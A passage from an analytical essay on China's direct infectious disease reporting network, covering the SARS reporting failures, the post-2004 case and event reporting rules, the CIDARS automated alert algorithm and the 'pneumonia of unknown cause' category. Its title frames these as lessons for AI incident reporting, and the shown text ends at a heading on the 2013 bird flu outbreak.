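# China's direct disease reporting network, its failure in Wuhan in 2019–2020, and what it implies for AI incident reporting

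## SARS and the reporting chain it discredited

China's direct reporting network is a national online system in which hospitals enter cases of infectious disease and health officials in Beijing can see them at once. The government opened it on 1 January 2004, after the epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2021) explains that the network was meant to stop local governments from hiding outbreaks. In spring 2019 George Gao, head of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), the national technical agency that runs the network, said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again. On 30 December that year, he learned from social media that an unexplained pneumonia had appeared in Wuhan. COVID-19 was the first large outbreak of a new disease to begin in China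 after the network opened, and most of the early cases had not been entered in it. *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better* (Yang, 2026) compares the network to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Governments planning a channel for reporting serious AI incidents have reason to ask how this happened, starting with the older system that the network replaced.

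### How reports travelled before 2004

China has collected figures on infectious disease since the 1950s. A doctor who diagnosed a disease on the official list filled in a card and posted it to the local disease control center (local CDC), which at the time of SARS was often still called an anti-epidemic station. Staff there counted the cards by hand and forwarded the totals, according to *Annual incidence and fatality rates of notifiable infectious diseases in southeast China*, which draws on the archives of Jiangsu province. *Surveillance systems for neglected tropical diseases* describes how the county's monthly total went to the prefecture or city, then to the province, then to the central government.

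Beijing therefore received only totals, and the Jiangsu records give an idea of how much detail was lost. For 1950 to 1990 they contain only the monthly cases and deaths for each county. Patients' age, sex and occupation appear only from 1991. Five unusual pneumonia cases in one hospital would barely show in such a table, even if the disease had its own row.

Reporting was also slow. A county's figures took 30 to 40 days to reach the Ministry of Health by post, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. Computers arrived in some areas in the mid-1980s, and *China Information System for Disease Control and Prevention (CISDCP)*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, the health ministry and China CDC officials behind the later network, describes the returns from 1985 to 2003 as digital. But the returns were still monthly and still passed through every level. Zeng Guang, China CDC's chief epidemiologist,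 told the magazine China Newsweek that the national epidemic meetings of the 1990s were sessions for settling accounts, to which provincial delegates brought their own abacuses (Cai, in *非典十年反思*, a retrospective ten years after SARS).

*IS-Driven Process Reengineering* (Xue and Liang, 2004) gives the most detailed description of the reporting chain just before SARS. It draws on interviews with eleven academics and health-computing specialists, whose answers were checked against government documents. The system had county, city, provincial and national layers. A private electronic network had linked these layers since 2000, but hospitals were not connected to it and reported by post or telephone. Reports went up every ten days or every month, and officials at each layer had to approve a report before it could move to the next. Xue and Liang hold these officials responsible for inaccuracy as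 well as delay.

Estimates of the total delay vary widely. Zhang (2005), in *Network strengthens war against disease*, a China Daily report on a symposium of senior disease control officials, puts the time from hospital to China CDC at 24 days or more. Xue and Liang give an average of eight to nine days for a report of a SARS case to reach the ministry from the patient's locality, and three to four days for a report of a diagnosed case to reach it from a hospital. The figures probably measure different things, since routine reports had to wait for the end of their reporting period, while officials were handling SARS as an emergency by the spring of 2003.

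A 1989 law made reporting compulsory for the diseases on its list. "Atypical pneumonia", as doctors first called SARS, was not on the list, so local officials had no legal duty to report it, and the law set out no procedure for adding a disease. Provinces also could not announce an epidemic without the ministry's authorisation. *Beyond pilotitis* also counts this restriction among the main weaknesses that SARS exposed.

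### SARS, November 2002 to July 2003

The first known patient fell ill in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong, on 16 November 2002. The best account of what followed is a chapter by Yanzhong Huang, a scholar of Chinese health policy, in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). Huang thinks the health system responded fairly well at first. Health workers in Guangdong noticed the "strange disease" by mid-December. A doctor in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, promptly reported a patient to the local anti-epidemic station, and the station must have passed the news up, because a team from the Ministry of Health arrived in the city on 20 January 2003.

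A week later, experts from the ministry and the province sent the provincial health bureau a report on the disease. It was marked "top secret", so only the most senior provincial health officials could open it, and none of them was available for three days. The bureau then sent a bulletin to the province's hospitals, but most of the staff had left for the Chinese New Year holiday. Under the rules on state secrets, any outbreak was secret until the ministry or a body it had authorised announced it. A doctor or journalist who discussed one before then risked prosecution, and Guangdong's health officials could not discuss the disease with their counterparts in other provinces or in Hong Kong.

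The public first heard of the outbreak on 8 February, when text messages about a "deadly flu" began to circulate in Guangzhou. On 11 February the province held press conferences and admitted to 305 cases. The same day the ministry notified the World Health Organization of the 305 cases and five deaths, and three days later the organization learned that the cases went back to 16 November, nearly three months earlier (WHO's *修订《国际卫生条例》 严重急性呼吸道综合征（SARS）* (2003)). On 23 February the provincial propaganda bureau stopped press coverage again, ahead of the March annual session of the National People's Congress, the national legislature.

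By then Guangdong's doctors knew the symptoms, the main routes of infection and the measures that worked. Almost none of this reached Beijing. When the first SARS patient in northern China entered a military hospital in the capital on 2 March, the doctors there had little information about the disease, and the city's hospitals repeated mistakes made in Guangdong two months earlier. *SARS Epidemic* (Ruan and Zeng, 2008) treats this repetition as the central lesson of the epidemic, arguing that ignorance of a new disease can excuse only the first province to face it. Beijing ended up with 2,521 cases, compared with 1,512 in Guangdong.

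Concealment in the capital was more deliberate. While the congress met, the city authorities hid the scale of the epidemic from both the Party leadership and the public. The army ran 16 of the city's 175 hospitals, and these withheld their figures from the health ministry until mid-April. On 2 April the State Council, China's cabinet, declared SARS "under effective control" on the basis of a ministry briefing. A week later Time magazine published an accusation by Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, that the health minister was lying. On 17 April the Politburo's Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, warned officials against covering up cases, and on 20 April the minister and the mayor of Beijing lost their posts. Gao Qiang, the executive vice-minister of health, had to spend a week checking the 175 hospitals one by one to find out how many SARS patients the city had.

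The epidemic ended quickly once the leadership mobilised. By July 2003 the worldwide count had reached 8,096 cases and 774 deaths, including 5,327 cases and 349 deaths in mainland China.

Secrecy explains only part of this. The top-secret report of January neither mentioned that the disease was especially contagious nor called for strict precautions, so its readers might have done too little even if they had opened it at once. Canada had no such secrecy rules and also struggled to contain SARS.

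### Who answers to whom

Whom officials worked for helps explain why they held back what they knew. Since 2003, the Ministry of Health has become the National Health Commission, and the provincial and city health bureaus have become health commissions, but the arrangement described here was in place both during SARS and at the start of the Wuhan outbreak.

China has five levels of government, from the centre down to the township. At each level a Party committee leads the government, and the committee's secretary is in practice the most powerful person in the area. Lv and colleagues explain that an official in a local health department has two sets of superiors. The leaders of the province or city issue binding orders, and the official's career depends on carrying them out. The health department one level up gives non-binding professional instructions. When the two conflict, local officials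 normally follow the binding orders.

| Body | Binding orders come from | Professional guidance comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Public hospital | Local health commission and government | Local CDC and China CDC |
| Local CDC | Health commission and government of its own area | CDCs at higher levels, up to China CDC |
| Local health commission | Party and government leaders of its own area | Health commission one level up |
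| China CDC | National Health Commission | (it gives guidance to the CDCs below) |

In early 2003, the health ministry in Beijing could send policy documents to the director of Guangdong's health bureau, but these counted mainly as guidance, and whether anyone followed them depended on the "acquiescence" of the provincial government. The provincial government also decided the bureau's size, staff and budget, so the director had more to lose by angering the governor than by displeasing the ministry. The head of a city CDC is in much the same position. China CDC supplies the technical standards and training, but Yang notes that the city center reported in practice to the city's own health commission and government.

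China CDC cannot give orders to a local CDC or a hospital. In 2003, government regulations made it the only lawful holder of SARS virus samples, but it still had to negotiate with local centers to get them. Disease control also had low standing within the government. The health minister had no seat in the Politburo, and one provincial governor told a vice-minister of health that before SARS he had not known what a disease control center was. According to Hu Yonghua, a professor of public health at Peking University whom Cai interviewed, the centers were losing part of their state funding at that time and had to earn income themselves, so they assigned their most capable staff to making money.

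Territorial leaders, who did have power, had reasons to keep quiet. Their superiors judged them above all on economic growth and social stability, and a street protest during an important political meeting could end a career. AFP's *China launches nationwide epidemic reporting computer network* (2004) attributes much of the delay over SARS to provincial and city officials who feared losing tourists and investment. Hu says central departments had long played down epidemics to protect the country's image and foreign trade, and lower levels copied them. But Hu also says local governments more often report outbreaks eagerly, and even exaggerate them, than hide them, because an epidemic is rarely anyone's fault and brings in central money. If that is right, concealment is mainly a risk when an outbreak looks embarrassing or comes at a bad political moment, and both were true of SARS.

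### The diagnosis and the remedy

Reformers concluded that information had been lost between the levels. Xue and Liang described the problem in terms borrowed from business management. A process is high in "mediation" when it runs through many steps in sequence, and high in "collaboration" when participants share what they know as they work. Disease reporting in 2003 had much mediation and little collaboration. Emergencies call for the reverse, because every intermediate step takes time and gives someone a chance to alter the message. Staff of the Shandong provincial CDC likewise called prompt and accurate reporting the key to preventing the spread of SARS (Shi, Jiang and Hu (2004), in *加强公共卫生信息管理 提高突发事件应急能力*).

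The reform was therefore meant to remove the intermediate levels of reporting. Hospitals would enter cases in a single central database that every health authority could consult, so reports would no longer wait for county, city or provincial officials to pass them on. *Public Health Crises In Comparison* (2021) describes the aim as linking hospitals, even in villages, directly to the central health authorities, bypassing the provincial health bureaucracy. Xue and Liang welcomed this as a radical change, though they thought central command still needed some intermediaries.

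The diagnosis closely fits Beijing in March and April 2003, because the city and the army had the numbers and the central government did not. It fits Guangdong less well. The ministry had a team in Guangzhou by 20 January, but the State Council did not meet on SARS until 2 April. A faster route from hospital to ministry might have saved several weeks before 20 January. It would not have shortened the ten weeks that followed, when the ministry already knew and the obstacles were the secrecy rules and the political calendar. Central officials bore a large share of the blame for SARS, larger than in Wuhan, where Huang, in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, sees local leaders as having played the more prominent role.

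The reform also changed the path of the data but not the lines of authority, so the clerk at the new terminal would still work for a hospital that took orders from local officials. In April 2004, in the week the network began nationwide reporting, an AFP reporter wrote that it was unclear how a computer system would cure official cover-ups. SARS had briefly returned to Guangdong that winter, and officials had reported the fourth patient only after the hospital discharged him, despite Beijing's threats of punishment.

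Huang was even more pessimistic, warning in the 2004 chapter that without deeper political change, China was likely to repeat the same pattern of cover-up and inaction. During the epidemic, the government had begun making local officials sign pledges of personal responsibility for SARS cases in their areas. Huang expected this to make lying more likely, because officials who feared for their posts would now have more to hide.

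## How a case report reached Beijing after 2004

The network that opened in January 2004 replaced counties' monthly totals with individual patient records, which hospitals sent directly to a database at China CDC in Beijing. This worked well for ordinary diseases, but reports of outbreaks went through a second channel that still required local approval.

### The law, the list and the deadlines

The legal basis for the network was established in stages. The State Council issued a regulation on public health emergencies in 2003, and on 7 November that year the health ministry issued Order 37, which specified who had to report diseases and emergencies, to whom and how fast. The legislature did not revise the infectious disease law until August 2004, eight months after the network opened.

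The revised law gave the network little legal basis. Shen Kui, a law professor at Peking University, points out in The Regulatory Review's *The Delayed Response in Wuhan Reveals Legal Holes* that the law has no article on direct reporting. It does not specify the threshold for a direct report, who must make one to China CDC, or whether a doctor should bypass the hospital's hierarchy.

Order 37 fills part of this gap. It makes hospitals, CDCs and blood services responsible for reporting, and it makes their staff and all village and private doctors individually responsible. It forbids anyone to conceal, delay or falsify a report, or to have someone else do so. Doctors who break the rule risk a warning, six to twelve months' suspension or the loss of their licence, and officials risk demotion or dismissal. But local health commissions handle most of the enforcement, and anyone who discovers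 a concealed case is supposed to report it to the local commission. The order doesn't name an office in Beijing that a doctor could turn to if the commission itself concealed the case.

To remedy one of the failures of 2003, China required army hospitals to report civilian cases to the local CDC, as other hospitals did, and the army's health department to report cases among soldiers directly to the ministry.

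Every notifiable disease belonged to one of three classes. The law of 2004 listed 37 diseases, and the list had grown to 39 by the time of China CDC's *全国传染病信息报告管理工作技术指南（2016年版）* (2016), a technical guide to reporting for hospitals and local CDCs. It gives these deadlines:

| Class | Number of diseases | Examples | Time allowed for entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Plague, cholera | 2 hours |
| B | 26 | Measles, tuberculosis, dengue, SARS | 24 hours, but 2 hours for SARS and pulmonary anthrax |
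| C | 11 | Influenza, mumps, hand, foot and mouth disease | 24 hours |

The two-hour limit also covered outbreaks of any other infectious disease or of a disease with no known cause. The ministry's 2006 version of Order 37 also applied the limit to polio and to human cases of highly pathogenic avian influenza. The ministry could add a disease to class B or C without a new law, and provincial governments could do the same for local diseases. Under the guide, hospitals were also to report pneumonia of unknown cause, a category with its own criteria.

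The deadlines for reporting a single patient began at diagnosis, so they did not yet apply to a doctor who had not decided what the patient had.

### From the doctor's card to a screen in Beijing

When a child arrived at a county hospital with measles, the first doctor to see the child had to report the case. The doctor compared the symptoms with national diagnostic criteria and marked the case as suspected, clinically diagnosed or confirmed. The doctor could report a suspected case without waiting for a laboratory result. The doctor then filled in a card, on paper or in the hospital's electronic records, with the child's name, identity number, home address, school and class, the date the illness began and the hour of diagnosis. Because the card included the school and class, someone reading the cards could notice three sick children in the same classroom.

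The card went next to the hospital's reporting office, which needed at least two staff in all but the smallest hospitals. They checked the card for gaps and contradictions, called the doctor about any problems, and typed it into the network over a connection closed off from the public internet. If the disease was in class A, they also had to check the diagnosis with the doctor and inform the hospital leader in charge. The guide did not require this leader's consent before the card was entered, though Shen writes that in practice hospital heads had to approve reports. Clinics with no connection sent their cards to a township hospital, a community health centre or the local CDC, whose staff entered them. Among hospitals at county level or above, 93.0% reported online in 2005 and 97.2% in 2014, according to *Epidemic characteristics, high-risk townships and space-time clusters of human brucellosis*.

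The record reached the national database in real time (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2011, *A nationwide web-based automated system for outbreak early detection and rapid response*). County, city and provincial CDCs could also see records from their own areas, according to *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems* (Vlieg, Fanoy and colleagues, 2017), which is based on interviews with Chinese and Dutch experts. Local officials could therefore no longer hold up a record once a hospital had entered it, but they could learn of the case as soon as Beijing did.

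The local CDC then reviewed the record. Its staff reviewed records every day, including holidays, and had to finish within 24 hours for a measles case and two hours for a class A disease. They sent doubtful records back to the hospital with questions and deleted mistaken or duplicate ones. They could restore a deleted record only if they had reviewed it before deleting it. The official statistics counted cases by the date of final review, so a case already visible in Beijing did not enter the published figures until the local CDC had approved it.

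In Beijing, China CDC's experts met daily to discuss new signals from the network and other sources, and sent the health ministry a report. They could not warn the public themselves. Shen notes that the law gave this power to the ministry and the provincial health authorities.

| Step | Who acted | Could local officials prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and card | Doctor | Yes, through the hospital |
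| Entry into the network | Hospital reporting office | Yes, through the hospital |
| Appearance in Beijing | Automatic | No |
| Review, correction, deletion | Local CDC | Yes, but Beijing had already received the record |
| Inclusion in published figures | Local CDC | Yes |
| Public warning | Health ministry or provincial health authority | Provincial officials could withhold their own, but not the ministry's |

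The network therefore bypassed only the three or four offices that had once stood between a hospital's reporting office and the database. A public hospital still took binding orders from its local health commission, and China CDC could not see a case in the database unless the hospital entered it.

### Outbreaks reported as events

Under the 2003 regulation, hospitals also had to use the network to report "public health emergency events". These included epidemics, clusters of cases with no known cause, mass poisonings and radiation accidents. *Surveillance and Early Warning Systems of Infectious Disease in China* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) lists eleven types.

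Unlike a report of a single case, a report of an event had to pass local review before it entered the national database. A hospital that noticed an event had two hours to telephone or fax a professional body chosen by the local health commission, normally the local CDC. A hospital connected to the network also filled in an online form, which that body reviewed under Order 37. If the hospital was not connected, the body checked the report, entered it within two hours and informed the health commission. The commission sent experts to investigate. Once they confirmed the event, the commission had two hours to tell the government at its own level and the health commission one level up.

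This was the old reporting chain with shorter deadlines. The body that reviewed the form was a gatekeeper, meaning someone who must consent before a report can enter a system. It answered to the government of the area with the outbreak.

The review was sensible because reporting an outbreak meant judging how several patients were connected, whereas a case card recorded one doctor's view of one patient. A mistaken outbreak report could also set off an emergency response. Event reports were rare enough for someone to check each one. Zhang and colleagues count 738 infectious disease events in 2014, mostly chickenpox, hand, foot and mouth disease, and influenza, in a year when hospitals entered 7.18 million single cases.

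The review took time, however. A central authority most needs early notice when a cluster of patients has an unknown illness, but the hospital may then have no disease name to put on a case card. Order 37 required a card within two hours for an outbreak of unknown cause, so the direct route was open in principle. The event channel suited such a cluster better, but it was slow even for a familiar illness. *Hand, foot and mouth disease in China*, an evaluation of outbreak detection, found that the first event report came an average of 10.0 days after the start of an outbreak in one study period and 9.1 days in the next.

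### Measured performance

The reporting and early warning system cost 730 million yuan, according to Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy director of China CDC interviewed for the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* in 2020. In 2013 the health minister told the standing committee of the National People's Congress that China had built the world's largest system of its kind. All CDCs at county level or above were using it, along with 98% of medical institutions at those levels and 94% of primary-level ones. The average time from diagnosis to report had fallen from five days to four hours.

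The coverage figures are fairly well supported. Zhang and colleagues count 69,881 institutions that reported cases in 2014, including every CDC, 97% of hospitals and 89% of township clinics. The minister's figure of four hours is harder to confirm. *2008年中国法定传染病网络直报质量评价*, an audit of the network's records from 2005 to 2008, found that reporting took an average of 0.57 days in 2008, or nearly 14 hours, and that the local CDC's review took another 43 minutes. *Enhancing regional disease burden estimates*, a more recent article, gives two hours. Reporting may well have become faster after 2008, but even 14 hours was much faster than the days or weeks the old chain took.

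The audit shows that hospitals quickly learned to use the network. In 2008, they entered 3.04% of cases late. That was a drop of about 90% from 2005, which implies that nearly 30% were late that year, the network's second. Local CDCs reviewed 0.64% of cases late, down from about 9%. Duplicates had almost disappeared, but western China still lagged behind.

These figures cover only cases that someone entered into the network. The average reporting times left out unreported cases, so they would have looked just as good if hospitals had omitted the cases that were most awkward to report. To find missing cases, inspectors had to visit hospitals and compare patient registers with the cards.

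The results of such checks vary. *Enhancing regional disease burden estimates* reports that hospitals failed to report 23.14% of cases in 2005 and 12.67% by 2008. The second figure matches the one in *中国医疗机构传染病网络直报管理工作现状调查*, a survey of 84 medical institutions in which inspectors found 1,634 cases of notifiable disease in the registers. Hospitals missed inpatients more often than outpatients, and only about three-quarters of the cards they filled in were accurate. Township hospitals did better than larger ones. *Analysis of Epidemiological Characteristics of Notifiable Diseases Reported in Children* reports that two later China CDC surveys, in 2013 and 2015, each covered about 2,000 cases and found under-reporting below 10%.

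Some sources give lower figures for underreporting, but these are less reliable. The 2008 audit put the completeness of reporting at 94.53%, which later writers took to mean that 5.47% of cases were missing. But the audit used the network's own database, and it is unclear how that could reveal cases absent from it. *How to select a proper early warning threshold* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) states in passing that under 0.8% of cases in China went unreported, far below what any of the hospital surveys found. Around 2010, probably about one diagnosed case in ten was still missing. The surveys could not count patients whom no doctor had diagnosed with a notifiable disease, because the registers did not record them as having one.

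Hubei, whose capital is Wuhan, was not unusual. In *2011-2015年湖北省医疗机构法定传染病信息报告质量综合评价*, Huang Shuqiong, Cai Jing and Yang Wenwen (2016) of the provincial CDC found that reporting quality had improved each year. They also found that county hospitals were well behind the rest and that the match between cards and online records had worsened for three years.

The network was less impressive at county level than in the national averages. *A survey of core and support activities of communicable disease surveillance systems* (Xiong, Lv and Li, 2010) reports on questionnaires sent in 2006 to every provincial CDC and 14 county CDCs. All 14 county centers had checked hospital reports and passed their results on to the county health department, but only four had heard anything back. Three had adequate equipment, and four paid their reporting staff for overtime. Most directors, including all the provincial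 ones, still thought the network did its job.

The network generally worked for diseases that had a name and a test. In November 2019, doctors in Beijing diagnosed pneumonic plague, which can spread through the air, in two patients from Inner Mongolia. The authorities announced the cases, and no large outbreak followed. Plague is one of the two class A diseases, so every hospital had a diagnostic standard for it, a box to tick and a two-hour deadline for reporting it. Yang Gonghuan later said that the network had handled plague and avian influenza well, but that both had been on a much smaller scale than COVID-19.

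### The automated alert system

The database gained five to seven million new records a year, too many for anyone to read. So in 2005 China CDC began working with the World Health Organization on software to scan it for unusual numbers of cases. The automated alert system, called CIDARS, went into use nationwide in April 2008. It covered 28 diseases at first and 33 a few years later, and it used one of two main methods for each disease, depending on how common the disease was.

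For rare and dangerous diseases, a single case triggered an alert. In 2011 the list included plague, cholera, SARS, polio, avian influenza in humans and unexplained pneumonia, with measles added as part of a campaign to eliminate it. According to *China Infectious Diseases Automated-Alert and Response System (CIDARS)* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2017), when a hospital entered one of these cases, the software immediately texted staff at the county, city and provincial CDCs and the national CDC in Beijing. No local official had to review the record first.

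A threshold of one case would be useless for mumps or influenza, which are always present somewhere. For these the software used the moving-percentile method, which compares a county's past week with the same time of year in earlier years. The current count, C, is the number of cases the county's hospitals reported in the last seven days. For the baseline, the software takes the same seven days, the two weeks before them and the two weeks after them from each of the previous three years, which gives fifteen weekly counts. It then finds a chosen percentile of the fifteen. The 80th percentile, P80, is the value that about 80% of the counts do not exceed. If C is at least P80, the software generates a signal.

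Suppose that a county is checking its mumps cases in May 2019. The counts in this table are invented:

| Year | Two weeks before | One week before | Same week | One week after | Two weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 2017 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 2016 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The fifteen counts, in order of size, are 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. Eighty per cent of fifteen is twelve, so P80 is the twelfth value, 7. If hospitals have reported nine cases in the past week, C is above the threshold and the local CDC gets a text message at eight the next morning. Six cases would not trigger a message.

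To avoid repeat alerts, the software applied two further conditions. For most diseases, C had to be more than three cases, and either C or its rank among the past counts had to be higher than the day before. The software reran the calculation every night, moving the seven-day window forward by a day.

A lower percentile misses fewer outbreaks but produces more false alarms. When the system started, China CDC set the threshold at the median, P50, to miss as few outbreaks as possible. In the example the median is 5, so six cases would have triggered a signal. In December 2010, China CDC raised the threshold to P80 for most diseases. It kept P50 for a few, such as dengue and meningococcal meningitis, for which it preferred false alarms to missed outbreaks.

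The system produced many false alarms. Yang and colleagues reported in 2011 that, in a trial in 221 counties between July 2008 and June 2010, there were 100,629 signals for common diseases. Local staff thought 1,371 of them worth a field investigation, and the investigations confirmed 167 outbreaks, or about one for every 600 signals. The 308 signals for rare diseases led to nine confirmed outbreaks, all of cholera, or about one for every 34 signals. From 2011 to 2013, staff nationwide received 960,831 signals. About 718,000 of these were for common diseases, and they led to 2,490 confirmed outbreaks, or roughly one for every 290 signals.

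It is debatable whether this was a serious burden. Yang and colleagues estimate that an epidemiologist needed about ten minutes to dismiss a false signal, or about 45 minutes a week at the 2008–2010 trial's rate of 4.4 signals per county per week. Staff answered nearly 99% of the signals in 2011–2013, half of them within an hour. But for the common diseases they settled almost two-thirds by looking only at the surveillance data, without telephoning the hospital or the patient. A quick look becomes the normal response when about 99 signals in 100 are false. Vlieg and colleagues note that the Netherlands, which has a similar program, decided against sending text messages because too many would be false positives.

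Evaluations of the software were very favourable. The best known is probably *Evaluation of the Performance of a Dengue Outbreak Detection Tool for China* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2014), which defined an outbreak as three or more cases within 15 days in one place, such as a school or a village. Local CDCs reported 30 dengue outbreaks between 2009 and 2012. The software generated 147 signals and detected all 30 outbreaks, with a median delay of three days after the first reported case. A separate evaluation found that the software detected 92.7% of hand, foot and mouth disease outbreaks, with a mean delay of 2.1 days.

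These results depend on what counted as an outbreak. The dengue study used outbreaks that local CDCs had reported. According to the study, the software would miss an outbreak from which nobody had reported any cases. Such an outbreak would also have been missing from the list of 30, so it could not have lowered the score. *Epidemic features affecting the performance of outbreak detection algorithms* (Kuang, Yang and colleagues, 2012) avoided this problem by inserting about 7,000 simulated outbreaks into real county data for eight diseases. The moving-percentile method found 69.71% of them, after an average of 1.65 days. The two standard methods tested alongside it found between 56% and 59%. Many of the simulated outbreaks were small, so the moving-percentile method may find a higher share of the large outbreaks that matter most.

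However good the algorithm was, it had no data to analyze until a hospital entered a case under a disease code. Yang and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that the software could hardly detect an outbreak before doctors had diagnosed and reported the cases. They noted that systems using media reports, school absences or patients' symptoms before diagnosis could sometimes be faster.

With both H1N1 influenza and H7N9 avian influenza, people identified the new disease before the software issued alerts for it. Developers added H1N1 to the software in 2009, when the pandemic was already emerging, and H7N9 in April 2013. Once H7N9 had its own code, the alerts worked well. By the end of that year the software had generated 183 H7N9 signals, 143 of which corresponded to confirmed cases, and local staff responded to them within a median of half an hour.

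The percentile method was also weak because it needed three years of earlier counts. Hand, foot and mouth disease became notifiable only in May 2008, so the developers had to use a different formula for it, based on the preceding days. A new disease would have no earlier counts at all. Only the single-case threshold could have detected it, and only if a doctor had chosen a category such as unexplained pneumonia and the hospital had entered the case.

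### Confidence in 2019

By 2019, officials had reason to be optimistic. The network had run for fifteen years without another epidemic like SARS, hospitals reported most diagnosed cases within a day, and local CDCs answered nearly every alert. In March 2019, George Gao told reporters that a virus could emerge at any time but would not cause an epidemic on the scale of SARS, according to the South China Morning Post. His claim depended on doctors and hospitals entering the first cases of a disease they could not name, and none of the favourable evaluations had tested whether they would.

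Preparations continued all the same. In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials took part in an emergency exercise for an outbreak of infectious disease.

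## How doctors were to report a pneumonia with no known cause

A hospital could enter a patient in the direct reporting network only under a disease code, and a new disease has no code, test or diagnostic standard. In 2004 the health ministry therefore created a category, "pneumonia of unknown cause", for certain patients whom doctors could not diagnose. It chose pneumonia because SARS and avian influenza, the two diseases it most wanted to catch, both appear mainly as pneumonia. The ministry also wanted to find clusters of other respiratory infections, including new ones.

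### Which patients qualified

Doctors often treat pneumonia without knowing its cause. The treatment guidelines that the ministry attached to its reporting rules advise that most outpatients with mild or moderate pneumonia need no test for the microbe responsible. The ministry therefore needed criteria to separate worrying cases from ordinary ones. The Chinese Ministry of Health's *National unexplained pneumonia cases of monitoring, investigation and management program* (2007) sets four, and a patient had to meet all of them and have no other clear diagnosis:

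1. a fever of at least 38 °C, measured in the armpit;
2. signs of pneumonia on an X-ray or scan;
3. early in the illness, a normal or low white blood cell count, or a low count of lymphocytes, one type of white cell;
4. no clear improvement, or a worsening, after three to five days of standard antibiotics.

The third and fourth criteria exclude most bacterial pneumonia, which usually raises the white cell count and responds to antibiotics, but not pneumonia from common viruses such as seasonal influenza. The fourth also delays every report, since a patient who starts antibiotics on a Monday cannot qualify before Thursday. In *不明原因肺炎病例监测和报告影响因素的定性研究* (Qi Boer, Wang Qing and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of why such cases go unreported, one CDC employee complained that this criterion does not suit patients who are already severely ill when they arrive.

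Two or more qualifying patients counted as a cluster if they fell ill within two weeks of each other and had a link, such as close contact or a shared home or workplace. To find such links, the treating doctor was to question patients and local CDC staff were to investigate.

A second set of rules covered clusters of any unexplained illness, including poisoning. Xinhua's *China issues plan for dealing with mass illness* (2007) gives the threshold as three patients with the same symptoms within two weeks in one place, such as a school, village or hospital. The plan, *群体性不明原因疾病应急处置方案（试行）*, also requires that experts at a county hospital or higher have failed to explain the illness and that some of the patients are severely ill or have died. Two linked pneumonia patients therefore counted as a cluster under the pneumonia rules, but not under the general plan.

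### From the ward to the network

Two papers by China CDC staff, both with Nijuan Xiang as first author, seem to differ on who had to approve a report. Xiang, Havers and colleagues (2013), in *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology*, write that clinicians reported cases directly to the network, and that expert committees at county, city and provincial level then reviewed each case before China CDC became involved. Xiang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, write that before a case could enter the network, the doctor had to tell a supervisor, who could pass the case to the director. The director could then pass it to an expert committee, usually made up of specialists in respiratory medicine, radiology and infection control, which decided whether to report it.

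The 2007 protocol largely resolves the disagreement because it includes both sets of committees. The hospital's experts met before a case was entered and the government's committees met afterwards, so each paper describes half of the procedure. The protocol's main text does not mention the supervisor or the director, whose roles probably reflect the normal chain of command in a hospital department. The protocol took effect on 10 May 2007, replacing a trial version from July 2004, and was still the national rule in 2019. The 2013 paper describes the local committees as part of the system from 2004, so they probably existed under the trial version too.

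| Step | Who acted | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the patient | Treating doctor | After 3–5 days of antibiotics |
| Review inside the hospital | Hospital's expert committee | 12 hours |
| Entry in the network | Hospital | Immediately after the review |
| Text message to the county CDC | Automated alert system | Immediately |
| Field investigation | County CDC | 24 hours |
| First outside review | County expert committee | 24 hours |
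| Second outside review, if needed | City expert committee | 24 hours |
| Third outside review, if needed | Provincial expert committee | To begin immediately |

Once a hospital had entered a case, officials in Beijing could see it, so the hospital's committee was the only formal check between a doctor and the national database. A single doctor's suspicion was enough to report measles or plague, but an illness the doctor could not identify could be reported only after several senior colleagues agreed that they could not identify it either.

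Hospitals had to respond faster to clusters, convening their experts at once and informing the county CDC at the same time as they reported online. Township clinics that could not treat such patients transferred them to a hospital at county level or higher, and that hospital, not the clinic, was then responsible for the report.

The outside committees only had to decide whether the patient had SARS or avian influenza. If a committee ruled out both, the hospital changed the entry to the correct diagnosis or, if there was none, to "other disease of unknown cause". According to the 2013 paper, nobody investigated further. A single patient with a new disease would therefore have left the category as soon as the experts ruled out those two diseases. Only a cluster was sure to get more attention, because the provincial CDC had to send specimens to China CDC if the provincial committee could not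 identify the cause.

### Nine years of few reports

Hospitals across China reported 1,016 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause between January 2004 and the end of March 2013, with fewer than ten in most months. The 2013 paper cites a study of every patient with community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital) in six hospitals between April 2008 and March 2009. Of the 1,506 patients, 442 met the criteria for pneumonia of unknown cause. If these six hospitals had followed the rules, they would have reported more than two-fifths as many cases in one year as the whole country did in nine.

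Qi and colleagues cite a smaller comparison from Chongqing, a municipality in the south-west. In 2006, investigators found eight qualifying patients in two hospitals there. All of Chongqing's hospitals together reported eight cases that year, but none was among the eight the investigators found.

The category did help with avian influenza. Hospitals had reported 39 of the 43 people in mainland China with confirmed H5N1, the strain that caused most concern at the time, as having pneumonia of unknown cause. Reports rose during the SARS scare of 2004 and the H5N1 outbreaks of 2005–06 and early 2009, then fell again. Doctors seem to have used the category mainly when they already suspected a particular disease. The ministry had intended it for patients whose doctors had no such suspicion, but doctors rarely reported those patients.

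Doctors also had little to gain from reporting. A doctor who reported a case had to help with the field investigation, collect specimens, supply records to the committees and move the patient to an isolation ward. In return, the doctor learned only whether the patient had SARS or H5N1. About three-quarters of the reported cases never received a clear diagnosis.

### The bird flu outbreak of 2013

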